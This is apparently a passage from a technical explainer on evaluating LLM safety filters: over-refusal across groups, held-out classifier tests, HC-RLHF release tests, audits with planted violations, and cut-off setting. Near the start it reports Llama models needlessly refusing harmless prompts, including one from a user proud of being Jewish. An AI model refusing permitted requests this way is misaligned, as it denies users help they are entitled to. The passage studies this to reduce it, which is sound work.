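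Averages also hide differences between groups of people. On ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with under 9% of harmless prompts overall. Al Hasan and Biswas also describe a case in which a user expressed pride in being Jewish and Llama-3-8B refused to respond because the reply might seem discriminatory. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any combination of group and model.

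Training data may cause some needless refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in safety training data into a stock refusal phrase and an explanation. They found that the stock phrases encouraged models to react to superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced needless refusals and kept safety at a similar level.

### Harms the labels never covered

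A classifier may also encounter kinds of harm that its training data didn't include. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested this by removing four risk topics from a dataset that covers 14. On three of the four, the classifier did about as well as a version trained on all 14 topics.

This is encouraging, but four topics are a small sample. Even if the topics were a random sample of possible harms and the classifier had succeeded on all four, it could fail on up to 53% of possible harms at the 95% confidence level. All four also came from the same dataset as the training topics, so they were probably easier than a new language or a new kind of task.

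This gap is wider for agents, which act through other software instead of only answering. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier trained partly on records of agents at work, warns against treating good benchmark results as a guarantee in open-ended use. It recommends auditing such classifiers across subjects, languages, communities and agent systems, and combining them with human oversight, logs and a way to appeal.

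### A statistical test before release

Safe RLHF trains a policy to meet a cost limit but doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a test that the policy has to pass before release.

1. Developers set some prompts aside and train on the rest.
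2. Training uses a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to stay within the limit. This leaves a margin for the final test.
3. The trained policy answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores its answers.
4. The developers compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

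For a limit of zero and $m$ held-out prompts, the policy passes if

$$\bar c + z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m} \le 0,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost, $\hat\sigma$ is its standard deviation across answers, and $z$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the developer accepts a 10% risk of error and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 prompts, the average has to be below about −0.2, and with 100 prompts it has to be below −1.3.

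The method guarantees at most a $\delta$ chance, 10% here, of returning a policy whose average learned cost exceeds the limit. This assumes that the sample average is approximately normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation when costs are heavy-tailed. It also assumes that real users send the same mix of prompts as the test. The guarantee covers only one test, so it no longer holds if a developer keeps adjusting a rejected policy until it passes on the same prompts.

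The guarantee applies only to the learned cost, which can differ from actual harm. If the cost model scores overdoses as safe, a policy that recommends them can pass the safety test, even with a very tight confidence bound. The limit of zero is also partly arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues fitted their cost model to comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe flags that set the zero point in Safe RLHF.

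In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted error rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. The true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, so 30 successes are only just enough to support the permitted rate. Every policy also passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. The pessimistic training seems useful. GPT-4 compared 100 responses from each method on harmlessness, and HC-RLHF won 46% of the comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 29%.

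### Fresh human audits

To test for harm itself, people have to label new answers. An audit should sample the answers the system returns, after any best-of-N selection or further training. In the Beaver experiment, labelling one admitted response per prompt would have found that 9.1% were unsafe, but 13.4% of the answers the full system returned were unsafe. Auditors should also label some blocked answers so that developers can see needless refusals.

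Labelling mistakes can hide a rare harm. Suppose auditors miss 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. They will flag 2.4% of a sample in which 0.5% of answers are harmful, which is hard to distinguish from the 2% they would flag if every answer were safe. A second reviewer, who can look up facts such as the daily limit, should therefore check every flag.

Checking flagged answers doesn't reveal the harmful ones that auditors missed, but developers can estimate how many they missed by planting known violations in the sample. If auditors find 80 of 100 planted overdoses, and reviewers confirm 12 real ones among 3,000 returned answers, the best estimate is $12/0.8 = 15$ real overdoses, or 0.5% of the returned answers. The estimate will be too low if the planted overdoses are easier to spot than the real ones.

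### Setting the cut-off by the price of each error

No cut-off is right for every use. Let $M$ be the price of admitting a harmful answer and $F$ the price of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when its expected price is lower, which means $(1-p)F < pM$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If admitting a harmful answer is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block anything with more than a 5% chance of harm. With the labelling errors from the start of the section, that threshold corresponds to a classifier score of $0.78 \times 0.05 + 0.02 = 5.9\%$.

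If harm is 99 times as bad, the true cut-off is a 1% chance of harm, which corresponds to a score of 2.8%. But answers with no chance of harm score 2% because of wrongly flagged examples, so even a small fitting error can put an answer on the wrong side of the cut-off. For very serious harms, better labels may therefore help more than a stricter cut-off.

The score also depends on how common harm was in the training data. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, but only one in 1,000 real answers is. If harmful answers look the same in both settings, and so do harmless ones, an answer with a score of 50% has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful in real use. Developers should therefore set the cut-off using answers from real use, or correct the scores for this difference.

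### From tested requirements to unseen ones

HC-RLHF and human audits test whether a policy meets known requirements on new prompts. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask whether a policy also meets requirements that nobody used in training. They define each requirement by a measure of failure, a source of examples and a maximum acceptable failure rate. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern stop signs and another collisions in hazardous situations. They measure the share of all requirements that the system breaks. Exceeding one requirement doesn't make up for breaking another, so a car that drives smoothly in ordinary conditions still breaks the collision requirement if it crashes too often in hazardous ones.

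Their simplest check draws new requirements at random, tests the finished system on fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes every one. Suppose a developer wants to reject, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any system that exceeds the acceptable failure rate by more than $\gamma$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of requirements. It is enough to test

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil \text{ requirements, with } k = \left\lceil \frac{\log 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil \text{ examples each.}$$

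With $k$ examples, the test detects a violation of this size at least half the time. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requirements have such violations, each draw exposes one with probability at least $\varepsilon/2$. The chance of passing all $n$ draws is then at most $e^{-n\varepsilon/2}$, which is no more than $\delta$.

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 5\%$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this takes 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. But a margin of 0.1 would allow a car that should fail 1% of the time to fail 11% of the time. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the total to about 416,000 examples. The test may also reject a system that only just meets its requirements, because chance failures become likely over so many tests.

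The guarantee applies only to the population of requirements the developer samples from. Many near-copies of the same requirement would make the test look broader than it is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to write requirements, but note that it may share blind spots with the system being tested. They also leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it can be expected to meet new ones.

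### A checklist

1. Write down what counts as a violation, and set the price of admitting a harmful answer and of blocking a harmless one.
2. Measure how often labellers miss or wrongly flag each kind of harm, using examples with known answers.
3. Before training, set aside whole kinds of harm as well as individual prompts.
4. Choose the cut-off from the two prices, and correct it for labelling errors and for how common harm is in real use.
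5. Test the filter together with the reward model, at the N or after the training that users will encounter.
6. Count harmful answers admitted and harmless ones refused, by topic, language and group of people.
7. Have people audit the returned answers, plant known violations, and check every flag against a reliable source.
8. Release the system only if the upper confidence bound on confirmed harm is within the limit. Repeat the test on fresh data after any change to the system or its users.
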